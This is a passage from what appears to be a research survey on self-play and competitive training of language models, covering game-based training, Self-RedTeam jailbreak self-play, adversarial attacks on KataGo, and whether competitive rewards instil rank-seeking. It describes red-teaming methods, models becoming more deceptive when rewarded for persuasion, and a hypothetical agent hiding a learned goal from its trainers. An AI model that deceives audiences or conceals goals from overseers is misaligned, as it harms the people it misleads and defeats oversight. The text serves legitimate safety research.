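*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses SPIRAL's setting with more games. One language model writes the rules of a new game, and another programs them inside a fixed template that controls the reward and the hidden information. A model from a different family then programs the same rules independently, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different outcomes. This produced 26 new games, for a total of 29 families and 336 variants when combined with SPIRAL's three.

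Training had two stages. The student model first imitated a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing these games against itself. It then played against its own copy and learned from wins and losses. Since training visits each variant only a few times, a separate running average for each one is unreliable. Li and colleagues instead subtract

$$b = \frac{K'\bar{y} + \kappa m}{K' + \kappa}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average result of the *K*′ other plays of the same game from the same seat, *m* is a prediction fitted on earlier results across the whole collection, and *κ* sets how much the prediction counts. In their main runs each game had five plays and *κ* was 4, so the four other results and the prediction had equal weight. The other results come from separate games, so this baseline avoids the GRPO problem described earlier.

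The table gives average scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks. The three imitation columns use the same teacher and the same amount of text.

| Model | Before training | Imitation, non-game problems | Imitation, SPIRAL's games | Imitation, GameSmith's games | GameSmith's games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
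| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

For the smallest Qwen model, imitation accounts for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained and self-play for the other 2.4. Most of the improvement therefore came before the student was rewarded for beating an opponent. The gain from imitation seems to have come from the teacher's reasoning, because the score dropped to 28.8 when the student imitated the same kind of game records with the reasoning removed.

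The case for games over other material is modest. Training on games scored 1.7 points higher than training on non-game problems with the smallest Qwen model, but 5.8 points lower with Mistral-Nemo. However, the non-game set drew on eight annotated collections and kept only solutions that matched a known answer, while the games needed no annotation. Increasing the variety of games from 4 families to 23, with the number of recorded games held fixed, raised the score from 59.1 to 63.5. All of the families are zero-sum, so this comparison measures the value of variety and leaves open whether a varied set of cooperative games would do as well or worse.

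### Attackers and defenders

The opponent in SPIRAL and GameSmith was a means to another end, but in safety training an opponent is more directly relevant because people try to trick deployed models into harmful answers. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender.

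The attacker receives a request and rewrites it, disguising it if it is harmful and making it look suspicious if it is harmless. The defender answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning, and a separate judge model classifies the exchange. The defender gains by avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker gains when the defender fails at any of these. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

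Liu and colleagues also prove that in a simplified version of the game, where a plain refusal scores zero, no prompt draws an unsafe answer at equilibrium. At equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If some prompt still drew an unsafe answer, which scores below zero, the attacker would switch to that prompt, and the defender would then do better by refusing. The guarantee covers only what the judge counts as unsafe, and actual training may not reach equilibrium.

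In practice the models became safer, but they were still not safe. The results below are for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The middle column shows a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks. For both trained versions, training also included ordinary conversation.

| Measure | Original | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Attacks that succeed, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
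| Attacks that succeed, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Conversation, wins against GPT-4o | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

Self-play clearly beat the fixed attacks on two of these attack sets and made no difference on the DAN prompts. It led to a few more refusals of harmless requests and, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lowered the conversation score from 24.7% to 21.4%. A stronger attack method that plans over several turns still succeeded 66% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 76%.

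When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using one tactic. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30% of attacks, because the defender kept learning to block whatever had worked. The adapting defender gave the attacker new problems, as the autocurriculum theory predicts, on a task whose purpose was to find weaknesses.

### Winning without getting better

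As with the tournament rewards described earlier, a designer can't tell from the reward in self-play whether the agents are improving. Baker and colleagues found that the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, so a designer who watched only the reward would have missed the new skill. A designer can also make the opposite mistake and assume that the versions are improving because each new one beats the last.

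Rock-paper-scissors shows how training each version to beat the previous one can fail to produce a better player. If version 1 always plays rock, version 2 learns to play paper, version 3 scissors, and version 4 rock again. Every version beats its predecessor in every game, yet version 4 is the same player as version 1, and each version wins as often as it loses, on average, against somebody who picks at random.

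Forgetting can cause the same loop in richer games, since a learner that has lost the ability to beat an old strategy may face it again later. Leibo and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to train against a large and varied set of past versions. Against an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors players, every move does equally well, so the learner has no reason to keep switching. Some forgetting is harmless. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program, rediscovered several standard human opening sequences and later dropped some in favour of new ones.

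Researchers disagree about how far an arms race can go in a zero-sum game, and even two papers that share an author differ. Leibo and colleagues wrote in 2019 that self-play seemed able to keep generating novelty in games as large as chess and Go. In 2024, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, including Leibo, argued that as players of a two-player zero-sum game improve, the strategies worth playing shrink to a small set that beat one another in a cycle, so the players stop having new experiences. They think innovations can keep building on one another only outside such games.

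Learning can also stop when one side gets too far ahead. Self-play protects against this when both sides have the same role, but hiders and seekers, or attackers and defenders, have different roles, and the same model may be much better at one than the other. As the stronger side's win rate approaches 100%, *p*(1 − *p*) goes to zero for both. A very low win rate makes progress slow and uncertain, but it doesn't always stop learning. The SPIRAL model that began with no recorded wins against Gemini did recover, presumably through an occasional win or draw.

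### The hole in superhuman Go

Self-play can make a Go program enormously skilled and still leave it with a simple weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an opponent, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. By playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, the adversary learned to make it form a ring of stones around a small group. KataGo misjudges how vulnerable such a ring is and loses it. The adversary won 97% of games, and the strategy worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned to play the strategy without computer help and beat several superhuman programs.

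The adversary is otherwise a poor player, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that amateurs beat it easily. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent can therefore win 97% of its games against a superhuman program while having very little skill at Go.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them. KataGo's developers had already tried the first, which was to start a small share of self-play games from positions with these rings. The resulting program stopped losing to the original adversary. But new versions of the ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 network, and 56% against the May 2024 network when it examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary found an unrelated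 trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, and it won 91% of games against the December network when KataGo examined fewer positions per move.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it had faced, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, still won 81% of games at a moderate search depth. The last adversary also beat the three intermediate versions of KataGo that had seemed most robust, which had seemed so only because their own adversaries had stalled in training. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that as well.

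That leaves self-play itself as a likely cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself faces opponents with the same blind spot, so it doesn't learn to exploit or fix it. Competition exposes only the weaknesses that the opponent can find. The defences did make attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched deeply. Still, repeated rounds of attack and defence were not enough to secure KataGo, even though Go has fixed rules and perfect information and the program plays far better than any human. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so these tests don't show how a current one would do.

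### What needs opposed payoffs

Difficulty can track the learner's ability without a rival. It can be set by any program that responds to how well the learner is doing, even one that isn't rewarded when the learner fails, such as the generators described in a later section as replacements for opponents. Opposed payoffs don't guarantee that difficulty will track ability, as the fixed opponents in SPIRAL showed.

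New problems don't depend on a rival either. In GameSmith a language model wrote the games, and nothing in that method restricts it to contests. Leibo and colleagues describe autocurricula that come from trying to cooperate. A group that overuses a shared resource may begin to punish the worst offenders, and then has to decide who bears the burden of punishing, which is a new social dilemma rather than a zero-sum contest. Their argument rests more on theory and human history than on training runs, so it shows that cooperation could supply new problems but not that it would match self-play.

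The rules of an environment, rather than competition, make it possible to score a result without human labels. A simulator can count the boxes a team has locked as easily as it can determine who won. Self-RedTeam has no such rules, and its opposed payoffs still depended on a judge model. Competition does have the convenience of producing a winner even when nobody knows what a good score would be, whereas an absolute objective needs somebody to define a scale.

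Pressure to find weaknesses requires something that scores higher when the learner does worse, but only the attacker needs that objective. The developer can reward a defender for safe and useful answers, scored the same way whoever wrote the prompt. A separate attacker can earn its reward for the defender's mistakes and be discarded after training. Self-RedTeam instead trains one set of weights in both roles, so the deployed model has also been rewarded for making its opponent fail. The attacker can also be a search method that needs no training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes one, MADRID, which looks for situations in which a given agent plays badly.

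## Whether competitive training leaves rank-seeking behind

A model that learned partly by making opponents fail, as in Self-RedTeam, may later work on tasks that have no opponent. The claim to test is that such a model learns to value winning for its own sake and will still give up some of its own score to finish ahead, even when only its own score counts.

Hammond and colleagues note that evolution may have favoured vengefulness, aggression and spite towards outsiders in humans. They suggest that similar traits could emerge in AI systems if developers select them for their performance relative to other agents, or set several agents to compete for the same resource. In February 2025 they wrote that two questions "remain largely unanswered": whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance, and whether such effects persist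 after fine-tuning. No experiment that makes this comparison directly seems to have appeared since, so the case that competitive training leaves rank-seeking behind rests on arguments and on studies of related questions.

### What the reward leaves open

Absolute and relative objectives coincide in a zero-sum game such as chess, so any chess training that corrects a program whose goal is to outrank its opponent also corrects one whose goal is only to score well. Even after a million games, the trainer knows that the program wins but not which of the two goals it has.

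This ambiguity alone is a weak reason to expect rank-seeking, because the rewards don't favor that goal either. Which goal the program ends up with depends on the tendencies it had before training and on which goal is easier to learn. A language model may already have a relevant bias. Hammond and colleagues point out that people tend to assume interactions are zero-sum when they are not, and that models trained on human text can pick up human biases.

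The argument that competitive training leaves rank-seeking behind is stronger when the game is not zero-sum and the reward is relative, because scoring more points and outscoring the opponent then require different actions. Suppose an agent can choose between 10 points for each player, or 8 for itself and 2 for its opponent. A relative reward favours the second option, even though the agent scores fewer points. Training therefore teaches the agent to give up points for rank, and the only open question is whether it will do so just in this game, in anything that looks like a game, or everywhere.

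Richard Ngo's essay *Multi-agent safety* (2020) gives a reason to think that a motive learned this way could last. Ngo imagines general intelligence emerging from long training in a rich simulated world, where agents compete for something like virtual food, followed by a little fine-tuning on real work. Suppose an agent learns to value amassing resources because this helped it in the first stage, and its developers then fine-tune it to run a company without hoarding. The agent could drop the old goal, or it could work out that behaving well for now is the best way to get resources later. It would behave the same way during fine-tuning in either case. Ngo thinks the agent is more likely to keep the goal, because that takes only one extra inference, while dropping it means removing something that training has reinforced many times.

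Ngo's examples of lasting motives are gathering resources and building coalitions, which help in almost any situation. Whether rank-seeking also lasts depends on the mix of training games. An agent is always rewarded for finishing ahead if every game is a contest. But if many games reward only the agent's own score, an agent that gives up points to lead loses reward in each of those games, so training discourages the habit.

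Ngo's remedy relies on the same mechanism. He would add human instructions to the simulated world and make them often oppose what the agents already want, so that only following them reliably earns reward. A commenter on the essay objected that agents might follow the instructions merely as a means to their old goals, as the company-running agent did. Ngo agreed that this was a concern but thought it would matter a great deal whether the task started 99% of the way through training or 20%. By the same reasoning, games that reward only an agent's own score should help more early in training than as a correction at the end.

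### Why the habit may stay in the arena

An agent can learn when to compete as well as how. A language model that plays poker reads the rules first, so it could learn to beat an opponent only when the rules specify one, or it could learn to always try to finish ahead (rank-seeking). Both habits earn the same reward in training, so the reward alone doesn't determine which one the model learns.

Even practised skills can fail to carry over. The hide-and-seek agents gained nothing from their shelter-building when a new task called for it. But those were small networks trained in only one simulated world, and social habits may transfer better in language models. *You Only Align Once* (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to cooperate and then moved it to Sugarscape, a different simulated world in which agents compete for resources and trade in pairs. On the paper's measure of how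 far agents lean towards cooperation, the trained and unmodified agents both began at −0.8. The trained agents moved towards cooperation by 0.046 and the unmodified ones by 0.002. The shift is small and concerns a cooperative habit rather than a competitive one, but it suggests that a trained social disposition can survive a change of setting.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich dispute the evolutionary analogy drawn by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that competition between AI developers is a form of natural selection and will therefore favour selfish, dominance-seeking systems. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection: systems vary, some spread more than others, and successors inherit their traits. But dogs meet those conditions too, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient ones by killing aggressive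 dogs or preventing them from breeding. Selection favours the traits the selector wants, and so far people decide which AI systems to copy.

This reply doesn't settle the matter for competitive training, because the trainer may be breeding for the wrong trait. A trainer who copies the winner of each match is applying a breeding criterion, perhaps without realizing it. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention fighting dogs and warn that "domesticated" should not be equated with "safe". They also agree that a truly Darwinian tournament, run for many generations, would produce agents that seek dominance.

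Boudry and Friederich's argument works best where developers can see an unwanted trait and select against it. Breeders have not always managed this, and the two note that potato varieties have turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. They also consider the objection that agents might hide their selfishness from whoever is selecting them, and reply that it assumes the selfishness it was supposed to explain. That is a fair reply to an account in which selection has to create the selfishness, but it doesn't answer Ngo, whose agent acquires its motive in one stage of training and has a reason to hide it only in the next.

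### A test with two copies of one model

A sound test would train two copies of the same model on the same games for the same number of steps, rewarding the first for its own score and the second for its lead over the other players.

The games would have to be non-zero-sum and let players affect one another's scores, since otherwise the absolute and relative rewards would train the same behaviour. Both copies should face the same fixed set of partners. If each played against itself, the copy trained on relative reward would meet more hostile opponents and might learn to be wary of others without learning to value rank. A third copy given neither reward would show how much rank-seeking the model had to begin with.

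After training, the experimenters would offer choices in which the option with the best rank is not the one with the highest own score. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) contains a menu that separates the two well. The last column gives the values of *a* for which each option is best, calculated from the formula for *U*.

| Option | Own points | Other's points | Lead | Best when *a* is |
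|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | below 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 | above 0.75 |

An agent that cares only about its own score takes A and finishes behind. An agent that wants to finish first, by whatever margin, has no reason to go past B. Ramamoorthy and colleagues say that in this menu, more points for the agent also widen its lead, but in the numbers they print, more points come with a smaller lead, which makes the menu useful here.

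Eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose from menus of this kind. Each model first chose without any competitive context. It could then revise its choice after being told that it was ahead or behind, and again after being told what the other model had supposedly picked. Some models maximised their own points, while others gave up points to reduce the other model's advantage. When asked directly, the models mostly denied any such tendency, so questionnaires would be a poor substitute for observing their choices.

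This is the closest existing measurement of rank-seeking, but it can't show where the behaviour came from, because the experimenters compared finished models from different developers and did not vary the training. Telling a model that it is behind may also suggest that rank matters, so a model that closes the gap could just be doing what it thinks the task requires. The instructions in the two-copy test should therefore state that only the model's own points count.

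Other explanations need ruling out as well:

- A model may misread the payoffs. Some menus should therefore contain an option that is best for both own score and lead, which any model that understands the numbers would take.
- Competitive training can add skill without changing goals. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models got better at inferring hidden roles and predicting other agents' decisions. A model with these skills might take more from others purely to raise its own score, so the harmful option has to cost it points.
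- A model may be punishing bad behaviour. Hammond and colleagues note that willingness to punish defectors is critical to sustaining cooperation in many settings. Pairing the model with strangers it will not meet again removes that motive.

Evaluators should then present both copies with the same trade-off in settings that nobody would call a game, such as dividing a computing budget between the model's own task and another agent's. If the relative copy sacrifices its own results for rank only in games that resemble its training, the habit is limited to those games. If it also does so when dividing the budget, and the absolute copy doesn't, the relative reward has produced a more general tendency to seek rank.

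To find out whether that survives, the experimenters would fine-tune both copies on ordinary assistant work and repeat the choices. *Alignment by Socialization* proposes but does not run a similar experiment on rule-following. It would train an open-weight model with human feedback and in a task-only sandbox, in both orders, and then measure how much feedback it takes to undo what the model learned in the sandbox. It would also raise the value of completing the task beyond anything in training, to see whether the model still follows the rule. Applied to rank-seeking, reversing the order would test Ngo's point about timing, and raising the number of points the model must give up for a lead would show how many it will give up.

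If we find no difference after fine-tuning, the model could still be hiding its preference, as Ngo's agent does. Hammond and colleagues suggest checking for this with "honeypots", which are test situations that imply nobody is monitoring the agent.

### Training to win over an audience

Among existing training studies, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closest to testing whether competitive training leaves rank-seeking behind, because it tested the same models before and after rewarding them for winning comparisons. Two open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 audience members, simulated by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, chose between them. Training then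 made the model more likely to write what the majority had preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of the messages.

The table shows results for text feedback on items the models had not trained on. The win rate is measured against the untrained version, so zero would be a tie. GPT-4o judged which messages misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

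| Task | Model | Win rate above 50%, in points | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased in both models. The gain in persuasion carried over from the simulated audience to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

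The 188.6% increase in social media disinformation in the paper's abstract is a relative increase, from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

El and Zou found dishonesty in pursuit of approval. This dishonesty harms the audience of customers, voters and readers. Neither message can change how appealing the other is, so a message beats its rival only by pleasing the audience more. Neither the training nor the tests gave the model a chance to give up something of its own to make a rival lose.

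The main experiments also don't show that comparison caused the deception, because no copy received an absolute reward. If each customer had seen a single pitch and decided whether to buy, exaggeration might have worked just as well. The link between deception and success is also weak in some cases. With the simpler method, the Qwen model's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, although its win rate changed by only 0.08 points. Some of the increase may therefore come from the fine-tuning itself. Training another copy on messages picked at random would help separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of selecting for success.

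### Cooperation in 25 released models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, measured behaviour much more widely but did not vary the training. In the study, 25 models from seven developers played 38 games and made 826,990 decisions. Cooperation rates in cooperation games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while an index of competitiveness ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38.

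The two extremes faced different opponents. GPT-5 Nano was one of 16 models that played each other as well as fixed strategies, while Opus 4.6 played only fixed strategies, once per pairing. That difference can't account for most of the gap, because in rounds after the opponent cooperated, Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%.

Low cooperation in these games is evidence of selfishness, because defecting raises the player's own score. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting gives a player both more points and a better position relative to the other player, so an agent with *a* = 0 and one with *a* = 1 both defect.

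Over ten rounds, maximizing your own score and outscoring your opponent can require different play. Tit-for-tat is a fixed strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Against it, a player that always cooperates gets 30 points, while a player that always defects gets 14 and leaves tit-for-tat with 9. The defector gives up 16 points to finish 5 ahead of its opponent, as a rank-seeker might want. But an agent that considers each round on its own would also defect every time, and in the example Affonso prints, GPT-5 Nano's reasoning is that defecting is the dominant strategy. We can't tell from its play whether it is seeking rank or considering each round separately.

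The last round, round ten, is more informative about the cooperative models. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time, even though no other player could reward or punish it afterwards. It gave up points to raise another player's score, which is the opposite of rank-seeking, unless it failed to account for the game ending. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine but never in round ten, as an agent maximizing only its own score would.

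Affonso attributes the differences largely to how developers train their models. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. But each new generation differs from the last in data, size and methods at once. GPT-5.4, a larger model, cooperated 48.4% of the time, so size may explain part of OpenAI's decline. Affonso acknowledges that observational data cannot identify the cause, and the comparison does not isolate competitive training. The results count a little against a simple version of the worry that competitive training leaves rank-seeking behind, since models that compete about equally hard in auctions and similar contests differ greatly in how willing they are to cooperate.

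### Cooperation after successive stages of training

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared stages of training in seven families of open-weight models. It tested three versions of each: the pretrained base model, the version fine-tuned on demonstrations of good answers, and the version then optimised for preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven social dilemmas against one another for 200 rounds, given a record of either the last 2 rounds or the last 40.

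Showing the models more history reduced cooperation, and the reduction was larger after post-training. Averaged over the six games with two possible actions, cooperation fell by 1.2 percentage points for base models, 8.1 after training on demonstrations and 10.9 after the final stage. The difference between the last two figures is small enough to be due to chance. With 40 rounds visible, the post-trained models also cooperated less overall than the base models. In a game where each player can pay to benefit the others, at its most favourable setting, base models paid 54.3% of the time, compared with 15.9% after demonstrations and 11.7% after the final stage.

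Withholding a gift saves the player points and also keeps rivals from gaining, so these results show less cooperation but don't establish a desire for rank. Results from one game, the traveller's dilemma, suggest the opposite. Each player claims an amount, and whoever claims less gets a bonus at the other's expense. A rank-seeker would keep its claims low to avoid finishing behind, but average claims rose from about 40 in base models to more than 60 in both later versions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

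The comparisons here cover different training stages, but none isolates the effect of training on contests. Most of the change had already appeared after the models learned from demonstrations. A developer who tested a model only before and after competitive training might therefore blame the competition for a decline that ordinary fine-tuning would also have caused. To avoid this mistake, the test needs a copy of the model trained with an absolute reward.

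Testing a single decision can also mislead. In a game where one volunteer is enough to benefit everybody, the final versions cooperated 2.7 points more than the demonstration-trained ones when asked once, but 7.3 points less in repeated play. The difference shifted in the same direction in all seven families. A rank-seeking test that relies on one-off menus could likewise miss behaviour that develops only over many rounds.

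The researchers followed one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven successive stages. A late stage of reinforcement learning on following instructions raised average cooperation again, but showing the model more history still reduced cooperation more than it had in the base model. This is a single family and the pattern isn't rank-seeking, but a developer who checked only average cooperation after fine-tuning would have missed the effect of longer history.

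## Training in mixed-motive environments

A mixed-motive environment can train an agent to prefer a high score to a high rank because the players may gain or lose together, which they can't do in a zero-sum game. An agent rewarded for its own score then has a reason to cooperate with partners who reciprocate and to stop cooperating with those who don't, while an agent that wants to finish ahead has a reason to defect against both.

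The prisoner's dilemma shows when absolute and relative objectives favor different strategies. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) uses a version that pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator loses 2. The game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts ten rounds on average. The table gives the expected totals, with the agent's points first and its partner's second.

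| Partner | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20, 20 | 4, −2 |
| Always cooperates | 20, 20 | 40, −20 |
| Always defects | −20, 40 | 0, 0 |

Defecting against tit-for-tat lowers the agent's score by 16 points but puts it 6 points ahead of its partner. Under the formula for *U*, an agent defects only if its *a* exceeds about 0.73, so rewarding the agent's own score discourages strong rank-seeking here. It would not correct an agent with *a* = 0.5, which cooperates anyway. Against the other two partners, which never react, defecting is best for both score and rank, so training cannot distinguish the two goals. Whether a mixed-motive game discourages rank-seeking therefore depends on the partners as much as on the payoffs.

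Joint gains also give agents a reason to bargain when they value things differently. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, built such a game, Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins each round. Each holds a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends a message, then both claim coins at the same time. If they claim more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims.

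If the player with the losing hand claims nothing, the winner gets 100 points. If both claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to the winner and 5 to the loser, so the loser's claim gains it 5 points and lowers the winner's score by 50. Over many rounds with changing hands, two players who yield when they hold the losing hand average 50 points each per round, and two who always claim everything average 27.5.

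### Cleanup and Harvest

Much of the research on mixed motives uses two grid worlds, Cleanup and Harvest. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes versions in which five agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and any agent can fire a beam that fines another.

In Cleanup, apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in an aquifer. Every episode starts with slightly too much waste for any apples to grow, so somebody has to go to the aquifer and clean it. Cleaning earns no reward, and the apples it produces go to whoever stayed in the field. If everyone waits for someone else to clean, nobody gets any apples.

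In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are left nearby, and an area that agents have stripped bare never recovers. Each agent gains by picking apples before the others do, but a group that picks this way destroys its own supply for the rest of the 1,000-step episode, so agents cooperate by leaving apples unpicked.

Hughes and colleagues checked that Harvest and Cleanup are both social dilemmas by forcing some agents to cooperate or defect. In Harvest they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, and in Cleanup they removed some agents' ability to clean. They then compared the payoffs for different numbers of cooperators. Agents that were free to choose their behaviour and were rewarded only for their own apples failed to reach good group outcomes in either world.

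The remedy that worked best in Harvest was a relative reward. It penalised agents for having fewer apples than others, which led them to fine the agents that overharvested. The penalty raised the group's total even when only one agent in five had it. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a weight of 5 on being behind and 0.05 on being ahead. With those weights, an agent that trails all the others has an *a* of 0.83 by the formula given earlier for inequity aversion. A high group score in Harvest is therefore no evidence that the agents have absolute objectives.

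Researchers still use these worlds. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test environments, includes three versions of Harvest, one of which requires particular players to defend a room.

### Why independent learners defect

At the start of training, neither agent has learned to react to the other. Suppose an agent's partner cooperates with probability *p*, whatever the agent does. With Baker's payoffs, cooperating earns 4*p* − 2 per round on average and defecting earns 4*p*. Defecting is always better by 2 points, so both agents learn to defect. Once both always defect, an agent that tries cooperating loses 2 points and gets nothing back. As Baker points out, agents stuck at this stage never encounter the varied behaviour that would teach them to reciprocate.

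An obvious solution is to sum the rewards, which the next section covers. *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a two-player example. When each player followed its own reward, the pair got stuck before reaching the best joint result. When they followed the summed reward, they reached it, but along a path that ignored one player's interests.

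Piche and colleagues found that language models learned to play greedily in multi-agent training, even though they had absorbed human norms of cooperation beforehand. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with a multi-agent version of GRPO on three games: Trust-and-Split, a prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the moves, and Split No-Comm, in which players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Every model ended at the payoff for greedy play in every game. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to claim as much as possible of every item, including those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands honestly and then both claimed all the coins.

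The models became greedy even though their reward was absolute. The GRPO baseline did not cause this, because Piche and colleagues calculated it from the same agent's results in separate games that started from the same random seed. As in Gathering, we can't tell from the behaviour whether an agent was pursuing a higher score or a higher rank, because claiming the coins with a losing hand improves both.

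### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues then kept the payoffs and changed how the models learn from them, using a method called Advantage Alignment. As in GRPO, an action's advantage measures how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces agent 1's action in round *t* in proportion to its own advantage, $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment uses this instead:

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k$$

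The trainer adds up agent 1's advantages in earlier rounds, using the discount *γ* to give recent rounds more weight. This sum shows whether the game has been going well for agent 1. The trainer then multiplies it by $A^2_t$, the partner's advantage in the current round, scales the product by *β*, and adds the result to agent 1's own current advantage.

For example, with *β* and *γ* set to 1, an action might lower the agent's own advantage by 1 and raise its partner's by 2. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to 3, meaning it has done better than expected so far, the action scores −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, and training reinforces it. If they add up to −3, the same action scores −7, and training discourages it.

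After the same bad run, training also reinforces harming the partner even when the agent loses too. An action that lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and its partner's by 2 scores −1 + (−3) × (−2) = 5. In terms of *U*, the new term gives the agent a negative *a* after good rounds and a positive *a* after bad ones. The aim is still to raise the agent's own score, since the method assumes that the partner favours actions that raise its own payoff and so can learn that cheating doesn't. But the formula applies whether or not the partner caused the bad run, so a developer worried about spite should test whether retaliation spreads to partners who did nothing wrong.

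The table shows average points per round for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over eight training runs. Where two numbers appear, the first is for the agent named first. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators are models trained on the sum of both players' rewards, and the defectors are models trained only on their own reward. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and defectors both follow fixed rules.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
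|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Two defectors | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment and defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

The trained agents cooperated well with each other and lost little to defectors, while unconditional cooperators lost a lot. Piche and colleagues also froze one of these agents and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new model against it. The new model learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned as much reward.

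The method also depends on two supporting changes. Without earlier versions of the agent as training partners, the payoff in Split No-Comm fell to the greedy level. Without the same-seed comparison, Trust-and-Split stalled at 27 points. Removing only the new term made every run greedy.

The results are promising but cover a narrow set of conditions. Two of the eight runs still ended in greedy play. When the researchers tried the same settings with Olmo 3 7B, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed text. The games have only two players, and training requires information about how well the partner is doing, although using the finished model does not.

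### Varying the partners or the rewards

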